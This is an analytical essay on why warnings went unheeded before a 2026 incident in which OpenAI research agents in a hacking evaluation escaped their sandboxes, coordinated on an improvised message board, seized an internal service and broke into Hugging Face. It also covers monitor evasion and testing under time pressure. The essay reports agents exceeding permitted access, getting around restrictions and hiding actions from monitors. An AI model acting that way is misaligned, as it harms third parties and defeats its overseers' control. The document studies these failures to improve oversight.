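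Warnings before the Challenger launch failed in at least three ways. People had come to accept the O-ring erosion as normal, managers overruled the engineers' objection to launching in the cold, and top officials never heard about that objection. Fixing only one of these problems could have left the others in place. For example, a rule requiring engineers to report erosion would have changed little, because they were already reporting it.

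The term "normalization of deviance" is easy to overuse. Every complicated machine has quirks that its engineers rightly learn to live with, and after an accident anyone can call the fatal one deviance. An investigator can ask whether people repeatedly relaxed a limit they had set themselves, without a reliable explanation of why the warning sign kept appearing. NASA went from expecting no O-ring erosion to accepting some, and then to accepting flights in which gas had got past the first ring. This is decent evidence of normalization, and Vaughan could show it because NASA had put each acceptance in writing.

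### Six weeks at OpenAI

The attack on Hugging Face began inside OpenAI's tests. In May and June 2026, the company was training several research models that it did not intend to release. It also ran ExploitGym, an evaluation of whether a model can find and use weaknesses in software. The agents worked in sandboxes, isolated computer environments that in many cases should have kept them off the internet and away from one another. OpenAI switched off some of its usual safeguards during evaluations to see the models' full capabilities.

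The fullest account of what OpenAI's staff saw and decided is in the company's technical report of August 26. In late May, an internal team saw an agent using a message board that agents had improvised on an internal service for supplying software. The team also saw agents reaching the internet without permission. In its chronology, OpenAI doesn't identify the team or describe what the team did next.

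On June 27, a security tool alerted staff to suspicious scanning inside the research network. Responders traced the scanning to an ExploitGym run and found that its agents were using the message board and going through the service to reach other parts of the network. The on-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop.

Late on July 4, heavy traffic from the agents knocked the service out. The next day, responders found signs that an intruder had gained administrator-level control of it. They took the service offline and revoked the agents' credentials. Over July 5 and 6, they blocked the weaknesses they knew about. The cybersecurity evaluations resumed on July 7. Agents were on the internet again by July 8, and between July 11 and 13 they broke into parts of Hugging Face's systems.

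In early July, the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents did not know about the message board or how much the agents' communication mattered. The people who had seen the board in May and June evidently had not told them, or had not made its importance clear.

| Date | What people at OpenAI did | Likely kind of unheeded warning |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Late May | A team saw messages between agents and forbidden internet access | Never reached the leaders of the July response; perhaps accepted as normal |
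| June 27 | On-call staff investigated an alert and advised against stopping | Weighed and overruled; perhaps accepted as normal |
| July 5–6 | Responders repaired the service after the outage | None: staff acted, but treated it mainly as a fault in the service |
| July 7 | Evaluations resumed | The May and June warnings had still not reached the response leaders |

Other signs went unrecognized. OpenAI's investigators later found that agents had written a file to the service as early as April 20, and that the first request for help on the message board dated from May 12. The company had safety monitors that read a model's written reasoning, but it was not running them on these evaluations. Hugging Face announced a break-in on July 16. OpenAI contacted it the next day, but only as a customer asking whether OpenAI's own data was affected. OpenAI found evidence of its agents' involvement on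 July 20.

The classification of June 27 is the least certain. On-call staff investigated the alert and understood much of what was happening, which suggests that they weighed it. But ExploitGym is a hacking test, so activity that looks like hacking has an innocent explanation, and people who run such tests every day may stop finding it alarming. OpenAI has not published the staff's reasons. Two sightings in about a month are much weaker evidence of normalization than NASA's written acceptances over several years.

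OpenAI also says the staff "advised" against stopping, but doesn't say whom they advised. If a manager took the advice, someone with authority may have heard of the problem in June. If the staff made the decision themselves, they had more power over the run than "advised" suggests.

The July 7 restart is harder to explain by a lack of information. The response leaders may not have known about the message board, but responders had found an administrator-level break-in at one of the company's own services and had revoked the agents' credentials in response. That was a good reason to ask what the agents would try next. The repairs closed the routes the agents had used but didn't change anything the models had learned. According to OpenAI, the research agents that rebuilt the message board on July 8 had been in training while the first board was open.

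Of the decisions in the table, the restart most clearly made a difference. The attack came from agents in the evaluations that resumed on July 7, so keeping those evaluations off would have prevented it, at least until OpenAI started them again. Acting on the late-May sighting might have done more good in the long run, because closing the message board then would have kept it out of most of June's training. But this depends on whether OpenAI would have found and closed the agents' other routes. Stopping the single run on June 27 would probably have made the least difference, unless it had also led someone to tell the leaders about the message board.

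The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* treats the company as having known about the internet access in late May. This is fair in the everyday sense, since OpenAI employees had seen it. It is less useful for finding the cause, because people making a decision can't use what another team knows if they never hear it.

Warning top executives may not be enough to stop the work either. Frenkel, Volz and Freedman (2026) report in *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn't Doing Enough About Security* that two employees emailed top executives about poor monitoring months before the attack. Mediafax's *OpenAI, avertizată ani la rând de propriii angajați. Problemele de securitate dezvăluite* (2026) relays a Reuters report on separate security concerns, including overly broad access to internal documents and weak checks on software tools. Five people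 told Reuters that these concerns had reached executives and the board. OpenAI replied that it keeps its most sensitive projects in separate, restricted systems.

Nearly everything outsiders know about the decisions in May and June comes from OpenAI. According to *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026), the company asked METR and Redwood Research, two outside organizations that study AI risks, to examine only the agents' behavior from July 7 to July 13. That period includes the attack but not the two sightings, the June advice, or the July repairs.

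### "Could" and "should"

OpenAI published two accounts on August 26. The technical report says that, with the benefit of hindsight, some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a blog post that summarizes the findings, uses "should" instead of "could".

Saying that staff "could" have acted on the signals leaves open whether they made a mistake, while saying that they "should" have acted is a criticism, because it means they had good enough reason to act. In the blog post, OpenAI also admits that weaknesses in how it escalated and responded to early warning signs contributed to the incident. News coverage such as Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* quoted the milder sentence from the technical report.

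OpenAI's use of "should" alongside "with the benefit of hindsight" leaves unclear whether staff had reason to act in June. If the reason became visible only afterwards, they did nothing wrong by the standards of June, though OpenAI would still want to change its procedures. If it was already visible, staff needed little hindsight to recognize it. OpenAI may mean only that its rules at the time did not require staff to act and that better rules would have. That reading fits the changes it announced, but the company doesn't say so explicitly.

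Neither word means that an earlier response would have prevented the attack, although The Next Web made that claim in its headline. OpenAI responded on July 5 by repairing the service and restarting the evaluations, but the agents were back on the internet within about a day, so a similar repair in May might have failed just as quickly.

### The new rules for stopping a run

OpenAI has changed what its staff should do when an alert arrives. Its monitors check models' reasoning and actions during training and evaluation, and the company aims for them to notify security and research staff within 30 minutes of finding worrying activity. The most severe alerts page someone at any hour. The people paged may end the experiment, and they are expected to pause the activity if they cannot conclusively show within 30 minutes that the alert is a false positive.

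On June 27, the run continued because staff saw no need to stop it. Under the new rule, if the monitor rated the alert as severe enough, a similar run would stop unless staff could show that there was no problem.

The term "false positive" leaves a loophole, however. The June alert was accurate. Responders confirmed that the agents were scanning the network, but decided that it didn't matter enough to stop. If staff call an alert false when the activity is real but familiar, the new rule would have the same result as the old practice. To prevent this, OpenAI would have to define a false positive as an alert about something that did not happen.

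The late-May warning came from a team's own observation, so a rule about paged alerts might not have applied to it. OpenAI plans to cover such cases in a separate protocol, which will set out:

- which kinds of behavior staff must escalate, including attempts to get past a boundary and unauthorized coordination between agents
- which teams must take part in the response
- who may pause or end the activity, isolate systems and approve a restart

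The last item deals most directly with what went wrong on July 7. Naming the person who approves a restart tells everyone else who should receive what they know. It would work better if that person also had to ask, before approving, whether any other team had seen the same agents misbehave. OpenAI's description of the protocol doesn't include this requirement.

Much of this was unfinished in August. The 30-minute rule was already in place, but OpenAI described the protocol in the future tense and said it was developing the tools to halt evaluations across the company and to end a run automatically if nobody answers a page.

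The rules also depend on people being willing to speak up. Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, including Tomek Korbak, its main technical contact with METR during the investigation. The three say their firings could discourage others from raising concerns. The company denies that the firings were related to raising safety concerns and cites a "significant breach of trust", according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). Outsiders can't tell who is right from what the two sides have published. Whatever the real reason was, employees may become more cautious, because they have to judge the risk from what they can see.

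A rule that makes it easy to stop a run will also stop many harmless ones. If staff receive dozens of alerts a week and nearly all are false alarms, they will probably start dismissing them more quickly, and they could dismiss a serious one too. How often a team should stop depends on how informative a warning is, which a simple calculation can estimate.

### What a tester's doubt is worth

Suppose a company is about to launch a model. It thinks, from experience, that 5 percent of its candidate models have a serious flaw. About 80 percent of flawed models pass its metrics, as do 90 percent of sound ones. An experienced tester raises a concern about 60 percent of flawed models and 10 percent of sound ones. This candidate has passed the metrics, but the tester has raised a concern.

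The numbers are invented, and the calculation assumes that the tester's concerns and the metrics are independent once it is given whether a model is flawed. Out of 1,000 candidates, 50 are flawed and 950 are sound. The metrics pass 40 of the flawed ones and 855 of the sound ones. The tester then raises a concern about 24 of those 40 and 85.5 of those 855, so the chance that this model is flawed is

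24 / (24 + 85.5) ≈ 0.22, or 22 percent.

Passing the metrics lowers the chance that a model is flawed only from 5 percent to about 4.5 percent, because flawed models pass nearly as often as sound ones. The tester's concern then raises that chance about fivefold. In this example, the tester's vague feeling is much stronger evidence than the good metrics, though a manager may think the opposite.

Even so, the model is probably fine. Whether to wait depends on what each mistake costs. Assume that waiting would reveal whether the model is flawed, that launching a flawed model costs B, and that delaying a sound one costs D. Waiting is the better choice if

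0.22 × B > 0.78 × D,

which means that B must be more than about 3.6 times D. Without the tester's concern, B would have to be more than 21 times D. If a week's delay costs the company $1 million, the concern justifies waiting whenever a bad launch would cost more than about $3.6 million.

Pausing an internal evaluation is usually less disruptive than delaying a product. If the possible harm would be 100 times as bad as a pause, staff should pause whenever the chance of harm is above about 1 percent. A rule like OpenAI's, which requires staff to pause when they are unsure, makes sense when the possible harm is that much worse than a pause. However, the on-call staff on June 27 may have been thinking only of harm inside the research network, which would have seemed far less serious than an attack on another company.

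The same numbers help explain how people come to treat a warning as normal. A manager who overrules the tester will see no harm 78 percent of the time. The probability that three such launches all turn out well is 0.78³, or about 47 percent, so nearly half of managers who overrule three warnings will have seen no harm. They may well conclude that the tester worries too much.

Managers who have seen launches turn out harmless despite a tester's concerns would be right to worry slightly less about the next concern. Suppose a manager initially thinks the tester is equally likely to be as good as described above or no better than chance. A concern then implies a 13 percent chance of a flaw. After three harmless launches despite concerns, the manager should lower this to about 11 percent. Someone who has begun to see the warnings as normal is in effect treating the chance as almost zero, which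 is a much larger drop than the three launches justify.

### Counting the warnings that came to nothing

The 22 percent figure depends heavily on how often the tester worries about sound models. If the tester worried about half of them instead of a tenth, the chance of a flaw after a concern would be only about 5 percent, barely more than without it. If the tester worried about 1 percent of them, the chance would be about 74 percent. In all three cases, an investigator who arrived after a bad launch would find that management had overruled a tester's concern.

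Investigators look for warnings before disasters but seldom count the ones that preceded harmless launches, which is a serious objection to most stories about ignored warnings. Without that count, nobody can tell whether a warning was a clear sign or one of hundreds like it, and hindsight bias makes the problem worse.

The count can also vindicate a warning. In the debate before the Challenger launch, managers compared temperatures only among the flights with damaged rings. Some of those had been cold and some warm, so temperature did not seem to matter. The presidential commission that investigated the accident added the undamaged flights. Damage had occurred on only three of the 20 flights at 66°F or warmer, but on all four of the colder ones. If damage had nothing to do with temperature, the chance that all four cold flights would be among the seven with damage is

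(7 × 6 × 5 × 4) / (24 × 23 × 22 × 21) ≈ 0.0033,

or about 1 in 300. The figure exaggerates the evidence somewhat, because the commission chose the dividing line after seeing the results. But NASA had all of these records before the launch.

No count is available of the warnings that preceded the Hugging Face incident. California's attorney general calls the attack "entirely foreseeable", according to *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (Los Angeles Times, 2026). The complaint says OpenAI told the state that it had lost control of agents in testing more than 80 times (Smalley, 2026, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*). *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (IBTimes UK, 2026) notes that the company itself reported these cases, that they are not confirmed attacks, and that no court has ruled on the allegations.

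Both sides could use the 80 cases. If most of them came before July and harmed nobody, the on-call staff had some reason to expect the June case to end the same way. But dozens of earlier cases would also have given OpenAI plenty of notice that its sandboxes did not reliably contain its agents. The dates and outcomes matter a great deal, but OpenAI has made only 27 of the cases public, according to the complaint. SGGP's *Bang California kiện OpenAI vì vi phạm an ninh mạng* (2026) relays this figure from NBC News.

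OpenAI says that its current monitoring system would have paged the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. It also says that it used what it learned from its investigation to make its monitors better at finding this kind of behavior. A monitor improved this way should be good at catching the incident it was improved on. The claim would be more informative if OpenAI also reported how many harmless runs would have caused the same monitor to page the team.

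The objection has a limit, because nobody needs a count of past cases to see that a sandbox has failed when an agent that should be offline reaches the internet. The sighting in late May was clear evidence that the isolation was not working, which was reason enough to tell whoever was responsible for it. It was much weaker evidence that agents would break into another company six weeks later. But the case against OpenAI's procedures depends only on the evidence that isolation had failed, not on whether the particular attack was foreseeable.

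Even the first depends on how the team understood the sighting at the time. OpenAI allowed internet access in some runs but not others, so the team may have seen an agent online without immediately knowing that it should not have been. The company now describes the access as "disallowed". That may have been the team's judgment in May or the investigators' in August.

A few records would go a long way toward settling these questions:

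- every alert and staff report about agents leaving their sandboxes in the year before the attack, including those that staff dismissed, with what happened afterwards
- the late-May team's messages, and who received them
- the on-call notes from June 27, with the reasons for letting the run continue
- the approval for the July 7 restart, and what the person who gave it had been told
- the full list of cases in which OpenAI lost control of agents, with dates

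For product launches, the equivalent is a list of every concern testers raised before each release, including releases that went well. OpenAI could start keeping one with little effort.

Someone would still have to review these records without being influenced by knowing the outcome. One way is to mix the June 27 alert with a few hundred past alerts, remove the names, dates and outcomes, and ask security engineers who don't recognize the June alert which runs they would have stopped. If most of them would have stopped the June run but few of the others, the warning was clear by the standards of the time. If they would have stopped half of the runs, or let the June one continue, the on-call staff did about as well as other engineers would have with the same information. Telling staff to be more careful would then probably achieve little, and the rule about when to stop would have to change.

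## Time pressure in testing and release

Anyone who wants to stop a launch or a test has to consider what the delay would cost. In the earlier example, a week's delay cost $1 million, and a tester's concern justified waiting if a bad launch would cost more than about $3.6 million. If the company has promised the model to customers by Friday and missing that date would cost $10 million, the same concern justifies waiting only if a bad launch would cost more than about $36 million. The deadline makes waiting much harder to defend, even though the evidence about the model is the same.

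This can be a reasonable response, since some delays are expensive. But the harm from a delay is easier to see than the harm from a poor decision. *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues, 2012) points out that when a government agency misses a deadline, everybody notices and the punishment is quick and certain, while the harm from a poor decision is uncertain, hard to measure and slow to appear. A manager in the same position will probably worry too much about the delay.

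### What a deadline does to testing

Testing usually comes last, so delays in earlier stages reduce the time left for it. If a company plans six weeks of training and three of testing, and the training takes eight weeks, only one week is left for testing unless the company postpones the launch. Staff then have to shorten some tests and drop others.

Teams under time pressure may read unclear results more favorably. With more time, they could repeat a test that gave an odd result. On the last day, they have to decide what the result means, and only the favorable reading lets them finish. Kroll and colleagues describe a similar use of weak evidence at Boeing, which suppressed many safety activities for a new subsystem in its 737 MAX-8 because of business pressure. Boeing argued to regulators that the subsystem's good record in a military tanker was sufficient evidence. But the MAX-8 differed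 in important ways, which Boeing did not explain to pilots, and fatal accidents followed.

Setting a launch date can also shift the burden of proof about a model's readiness from the people who want to launch to the people who want to wait. This matters most when there is little evidence either way. On the evening before the Challenger launch, Morton Thiokol's engineers had no data from flights as cold as the forecast, so they could not prove that the cold would be dangerous. OpenAI's 30-minute rule for severe alerts moves the burden back, because staff are expected to pause unless they can show that the alert is false.

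### Rasmussen's drift model

Jens Rasmussen, a Danish safety researcher, explained how such pressure could build up over years without anyone deciding to take a large risk. In *Risk management in a dynamic society* (1997), he describes work as taking place within three boundaries: beyond the first, the organization goes out of business; beyond the second, the workload is more than people will accept; and beyond the third, the work is no longer safe.

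Managers demand efficiency to avoid economic failure, and staff look for easier ways to do things to avoid an unacceptable workload. Both pressures tend to move work toward the limit of safe performance. People constantly try small variations in how they work and keep the ones that save money or effort. A company that cut its testing time by 10 percent with each of ten releases would end up with about 35 percent of the original time, and every cut would look safe if nothing went wrong.

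Having several layers of defense can hide the drift. If one team skips a check while the others still do theirs, nothing bad happens and nobody notices. How much a team can safely skip depends on what other teams have already skipped, which the team usually doesn't know. Rasmussen's example is the ferry Herald of Free Enterprise, which capsized off the Belgian port of Zeebrugge in 1987. He traces the accident to separate decisions about the ship's design, its cargo, its passenger numbers, the berths and the timetable. Each decision-maker was trying to save money or time in their own part of the business and could not see how the decisions would combine.

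The model is plausible, but Rasmussen supports it mainly with reports on disasters such as Zeebrugge, Bhopal and Chernobyl. He doesn't compare the organizations involved with others that faced the same pressure and had no disaster. *Modeling Rasmussen’s Dynamic Modeling Problem* describes a computer simulation of his model that reproduces the drift. The simulation shows that his assumptions can produce this result, but not how often real organizations drift. To estimate that, researchers would need to study many decisions made under deadlines, including ones that turned out well.

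### Drug approvals just before a deadline

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) provides such a record. It had no time limits for reviewing new drugs until a 1992 law set deadlines and charged drug companies fees to pay for more staff. The deadline is now six months for the most urgently needed drugs and, since 1997, ten months for most others.

Carpenter and colleagues found that FDA drug approvals piled up just before deadlines. Drugs approved in that period also had higher rates of later safety problems, including market withdrawals and severe warnings. The agency's advisory committee records suggested that this was partly because officials near a deadline gave too little attention to a drug's label and to how they would explain its risks.

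However, a drug whose review runs up to the deadline may simply be a harder case. In *Time Enough for Safety*, Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli argue that the analysis left out such obvious factors and used data with several clear errors. When they corrected it, the link between deadlines and safety problems was neither robust nor statistically significant. The dispute was already several years old. Pink Sheet's *Have PDUFA Dates Increased Safety Issues?* describes the FDA preparing to rebut an earlier study that also found a link. The agency had an interest in defending its reviews, but that does not make the data errors less serious.

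The evidence from drug approvals is fairly good that deadlines change when people decide, but much weaker that they make the decisions worse. Serious drug problems are rare, so a real effect could easily go undetected. AI companies don't publish comparable records of how long they tested each model and what went wrong afterwards, so outsiders have to rely on individual cases.

### Reports of rushed testing at OpenAI

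The best evidence of schedule pressure at an AI company comes from messages seen by the New York Times. Frenkel and colleagues reported there on September 29, 2026, that two OpenAI employees had emailed top executives months before the July attack on Hugging Face, worried that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing. According to the full report, which DT Next reprinted, executives answered that the tests had to go ahead as quickly as possible so the models would come out on time. The employees say the company added no security protocols.

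According to the report, executives answered the two employees and chose to keep to the schedule, although it also says the executives ignored the employees. The reporters saw the employees' messages, but it is less clear whether they saw the executives' answer or only heard about it. The claim that nothing changed comes from the employees, who spoke anonymously.

Drew Pusateri, an OpenAI spokesman, replied that the company takes security concerns seriously and has internal channels for reporting them. He also said it recognized "a need to move faster" in improving its security. He did not dispute or explain the exchange in the statements the Times reported. The Times discloses in the report that it is suing OpenAI over copyright.

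Two older newspaper reports rely more on anonymous accounts. In July 2024, the Washington Post reported that OpenAI's safety staff had felt pressure to rush a new set of tests for catastrophic risks so that GPT-4o could launch that May. They finished the tests in about a week. OpenAI said it had not cut corners but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful. In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that testers who once had months to test a new OpenAI model now had days. OpenAI replied that it had made its testing more efficient, partly through automation. The company has changed its testing since these reports.

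Plaintiffs have made stronger claims in lawsuits, but a complaint gives only one side's account. The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide after long conversations with ChatGPT, sued OpenAI in August 2025. They allege that the company moved up GPT-4o's launch to beat Google and cut months of planned safety testing to a week. In November 2025, OpenAI denied in court that it had caused his death. The Washington Post also reported the one-week figure, so the complaint may not be independent evidence for it.

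California's lawsuit of November 2026 makes a broader allegation about OpenAI's culture. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes the state's attorney general as saying that it "prioritizes growth and rapid model development over safety and accountability". The case is at an early stage, and the quoted claim doesn't identify a particular decision.

### Whether more time would have helped

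AI companies are nearly always in a hurry, even before launches that go well. Time pressure therefore explains a failure only if someone shortened or skipped a particular check because of it, and that check would probably have caught the fault.

A simple model shows how much depends on what the tests cover. Suppose that testers find any fault their tests cover at a constant rate, after four weeks on average. The chance that they still haven't found it after *t* weeks is e^(−t/4), which is 77.9 percent after one week and 13.5 percent after eight. If a company cuts testing from eight weeks to one and the fault gets through, the chance that the full eight weeks would have caught it is

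(0.779 − 0.135) / 0.779 ≈ 0.83, or 83 percent.

Now suppose there is only a 10 percent chance that the tests cover this kind of fault at all. The chance of missing it is 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.779 ≈ 0.978 after one week and 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.135 ≈ 0.914 after eight. The chance that the full eight weeks would have caught the fault falls to

(0.978 − 0.914) / 0.978 ≈ 0.07, or 7 percent.

The cut is just as severe in both examples, but in the second it probably made no difference.

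| Failure | Evidence of time pressure | Check that may have suffered | Would it have caught the fault? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o's conversations with Adam Raine | Anonymous accounts and a lawsuit | Tests for catastrophic risks | Probably not |
| GPT-4o's flattery, April 2025 | General reports, none about this update | None known | No check to assess |
| Attack on Hugging Face, July 2026 | Employees' messages and the reported answer | Monitoring of models during tests | Probably |

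In the Raine case, the tests that the Washington Post described covered dangers such as help with biological weapons or cyberattacks. More time on them would probably not have revealed how GPT-4o behaved over months with a distressed teenager. The complaint refers to safety testing more generally, so it matters whether OpenAI's original plan included long conversations with vulnerable users. If it did, and staff dropped that part to meet the release date, the family's argument would be much stronger. The test plan from the spring of 2024 should settle this.

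OpenAI's April 2025 update, which made its model flatter users, went through all four of the company's usual checks, but none included a specific test for sycophancy. Staff may have been too busy to add one, or they may have thought the existing tests were enough. OpenAI had not announced the update in advance, so it had no public deadline. Time pressure may have contributed, but OpenAI's account contains no evidence that it did.

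The Hugging Face case is the strongest. OpenAI was not running its safety monitors on the evaluations that led to the attack. Even a much weaker monitor than its current one would have had a reasonable chance of noticing agents that had been on the internet for days.

It is harder to show that the monitors were missing because of the schedule. The two employees wrote about the company's newest models in general, and several of the research models OpenAI was training that spring had no launch date because it did not intend to release them. Staff may also have left the monitors off because of the cost, or because they trusted the sandboxes. The emails link the missing monitors to the schedule fairly directly if they mention these evaluations, but if they concern other tests, they show only how executives weighed speed against monitoring. The restart of the evaluations on July 7, two days after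 responders took a compromised service offline, also looks hurried, but OpenAI hasn't explained its timing.

Unlike most safety checks, monitoring also runs during the test instead of after it. Building a monitor takes engineers' time, but using one needn't delay a release by much. If the Times reported their answer accurately, the executives may have turned down a precaution that would have delayed the release by only a few days.

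### When the schedule gave way

OpenAI's decisions later in 2026 are the main evidence that safety concerns can delay its work. The company says it will slow or stop work on systems it cannot adequately safeguard, and cites its two-week training pause that August as an example. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks*, the pause followed both the Hugging Face attack and early signs that the upcoming Astra model might be dangerously good at hacking.

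A second pause began in September, after a research model used a configuration error to get limited internet access. During this pause, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of its research environments. The agents found previously unknown software flaws, some of which let them reach the live internet. The company made repairs and resumed training 11 days after the pause began, on October 1, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

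Outsiders can't easily judge whether 11 days was enough. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that METR and Redwood Research, which had examined the Hugging Face attack, found several other weaknesses in OpenAI's systems, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from the monitors. Their review took place earlier in the year, so it doesn't show that the pause failed. OpenAI says it has fixed every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood have not verified this.

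The decision to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra is better evidence than either pause, because it delayed a product before the public could use it. OpenAI's researchers had raised security concerns about the model. Beaumont (2026), in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, quotes Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, as saying the model "didn't quite meet the bar". It was more persistent in completing tasks, and OpenAI needed to balance that persistence against unauthorized behavior. In July, OpenAI had described the same problem in another model, which often kept trying when it met a limit, including by looking for ways to act outside its sandbox. Earlier models had stopped and returned to the user.

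In April 2025, testers' doubts did not stop a launch. All of these delays came after the attack on Hugging Face, when another incident would have done OpenAI far more harm. Rivals were also calling for a slower pace, which probably meant OpenAI had less to lose by waiting. The company announced the Astra delay a day before AI executives were due to meet President Trump. Its decisions show that it will delay when the danger is obvious and the public is watching, but they are weaker evidence of how it would respond to a vague warning when public attention is low.

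In June 2026, before the attack, the US government asked OpenAI to stagger the release of GPT-5.6, with customer-by-customer approval, because of security concerns, according to Stan (2026) in *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model’s release*.

The pauses are consistent with Rasmussen's model. He argued that safety campaigns move work back from the boundary, but only while somebody keeps up the effort. If OpenAI were still delaying releases over modest concerns after several years without a serious incident, that would be evidence against his model.

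### Pressure from competitors

If every AI company is racing the others, the time pressure is industry-wide, and one company can do only so much to reduce it. Suppose four more weeks of testing would save a company $30 million in expected harm. If it waits and its rival doesn't, it loses $50 million in business to the rival and ends up $20 million worse off. If both wait, each loses only $10 million in business and ends up $20 million better off.

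The two companies could agree to test for longer before launching, but each would be tempted to break the agreement. A company that launched while its rival waited would gain $50 million in business, compared with $20 million if it kept the agreement. The agreement is therefore much more likely to last if outsiders can check that both companies are following it.

This argument doesn't hold if the extra testing would save more than $50 million, because waiting then pays even if the rival doesn't wait. A company that expects another attack like the one on Hugging Face could easily be in that position. Competition also can't explain why some companies have more failures than others facing the same competition, just as ordinary tiredness couldn't explain the Bonanza's high accident rate.

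The Times reports that OpenAI's models have been involved in more known incidents of concerning behavior than any other company's. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former employee and critic of the company, told the newspaper that this was in some sense a problem specific to OpenAI, though he thought its rivals were not much better. The number of known incidents also depends on how hard a company looks for them, and OpenAI has been reviewing its agents' past activity since July.

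A company can act on time pressure by itself, but adding weeks to the schedule may not work. Rasmussen warns that people tend to use up extra safety margins, and he recommends making the boundary of safe operation visible to the people doing the work. To do this, an AI company could set a launch date only after listing the tests a model must pass. It could then record every test that staff shorten or drop, and who agreed to the change. The records would take little time to keep, and each team could see what the others had already cut.

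Outside evaluators could then check the records. In November 2026, OpenAI signed agreements with four organizations that will examine its models and safeguards from inside the company. But thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, notes that this falls short of Sam Altman's pledge in September to give evaluators the same access as employees. The four organizations plan to study questions such as whether models could secretly work against their developers and whether monitors would notice. None of them has a stated task of comparing the planned testing with what staff actually did.

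One of the four, Apollo Research, can't publish information from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. This significantly limits any investigation of time pressure, because people are more likely to mention it to a colleague than to write it in a test report. Evaluators also need employees who are willing to talk. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter to OpenAI's oversight bodies, Korbak, Wang and Balesni say their former colleagues are now afraid to speak openly. OpenAI had fired the three before they wrote it, so they have an interest in how people see their dismissal. But if they are right, some employees who know which tests the company cut may not tell an evaluator.

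## What is left for the model to explain

OpenAI could have prevented the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face by keeping its cybersecurity evaluations off, and it would have had a good chance of stopping the attack if it had monitored them. Neither point explains why agents broke into another company to pass a software exercise. The model may explain part of this, but people who write about such failures disagree about how much.

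### Three positions

Kroll and colleagues hold that safety is a property of the whole system, including the people, incentives and procedures around a model. They call it emergent, meaning that it depends on how the parts interact and can't be found by examining one part. A model's score on an alignment or robustness test describes only one component, so in their view such scores are necessary but don't show that a system is safe. They also think much current work on AI safety shifts responsibility onto front-line developers and users.

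In *The Hugging Face Incident Is Not an AI Story*, the security engineer Horatau (2026) describes the attack as an ordinary failure of security operations. OpenAI put a model trained to find weaknesses in an environment that was not built to contain hostile code. The agents ran in separate containers, but they could all reach one shared service that was connected to the internet, and many logged in to it with the same credentials. Modern browser makers, by contrast, assume that an attacker will eventually escape the sandbox, so they add further defenses. Horatau argues that almost everything OpenAI presents as a finding about the model's capability depends on both the model and its environment.

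In the thezvi blog post *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, Mowshowitz (2026) sees some good fixes in OpenAI's plan, but he disagrees with the company that its problem is "mostly prosaic." He also complains that OpenAI's technical report quotes almost none of the models' reasoning. He worries that the model's disposition, its stable tendency to act in a certain way across situations, may be dangerous, and a better sandbox would not change that.

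These positions conflict less than their tone suggests. A joint property of a model and its environment is still partly a property of the model, and Kroll and colleagues accept that good components are necessary. The positions differ mainly on what another model would have done in the same sandbox and what the same model would do somewhere else, both of which a developer can find out.

### Changing one side at a time

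An investigator can apply the earlier counterfactual test twice, first changing only the process and then changing only the model. If either change makes the failure rarer, the thing changed contributed to it. "Process" means everything around the finished model, such as its instructions, tasks, sandbox and monitors. It excludes training, because changing the training changes the model.

Suppose a developer runs two models with weak and strong safeguards and counts how often an agent breaks into something outside its task:

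| | Weak safeguards | Strong safeguards |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Persistent model | 40% of runs | 0.4% |
| Restrained model | 4% | 0.04% |

If a developer starts with the persistent model and weak safeguards, better safeguards alone would prevent 99 percent of the break-ins, and switching to the restrained model alone would prevent 90 percent. These figures add up to more than 100 percent, so it makes no sense to ask what share of the failure belongs to the model, any more than it does to ask how much of a field's area comes from its length. A developer can still ask which change is cheaper or more reliable.

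If the restrained model also broke out in 40 percent of runs with weak safeguards, the choice between these two models would explain nothing, and Horatau's reading would look right.

### The test applied to OpenAI's agents

After the attack, OpenAI built an evaluation to measure how often a model compromises systems outside its task while working on ExploitGym, the hacking test OpenAI's agents had been taking. In preliminary experiments, the rate could fall by more than 99 percent when the model ran with the instructions and surrounding software that OpenAI's customers get. Research models normally get much shorter, generic instructions. OpenAI also found that its auto-review system, in which a second model checks risky actions before they happen, would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run it tested.

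A 100-fold drop without retraining is strong evidence that the process mattered, but the experiment is hard to interpret. "Could fall" may describe the best case, and OpenAI gives neither the original rate nor the name of the model it tested. OpenAI had quarantined IM1, the unreleased research model that led the attack. According to the METR and Redwood Research report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), OpenAI said its own researchers could not query IM1. The 100-fold figure may therefore come from a different model.

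OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, and about 700 joined the attack. If that number had fallen by the same factor, about seven would still have joined. One agent started the main message board and one found the working Hugging Face credentials, so seven might have been enough to begin an attack, though with far fewer helpers.

Instructions are also an unusual safeguard because they work only if the model tends to follow them. ExploitGym instructed the agents to use one particular weakness in each program, and the agents spent days trying to get around this restriction.

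OpenAI's figures on task design are easier to use. None of its models had ever produced a correct answer to 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks. Those tasks made up 22 percent of the test but 93 percent of the tasks that came up on the message board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up as a solved one:

(0.93 / 198) / (0.07 / 700) ≈ 47.

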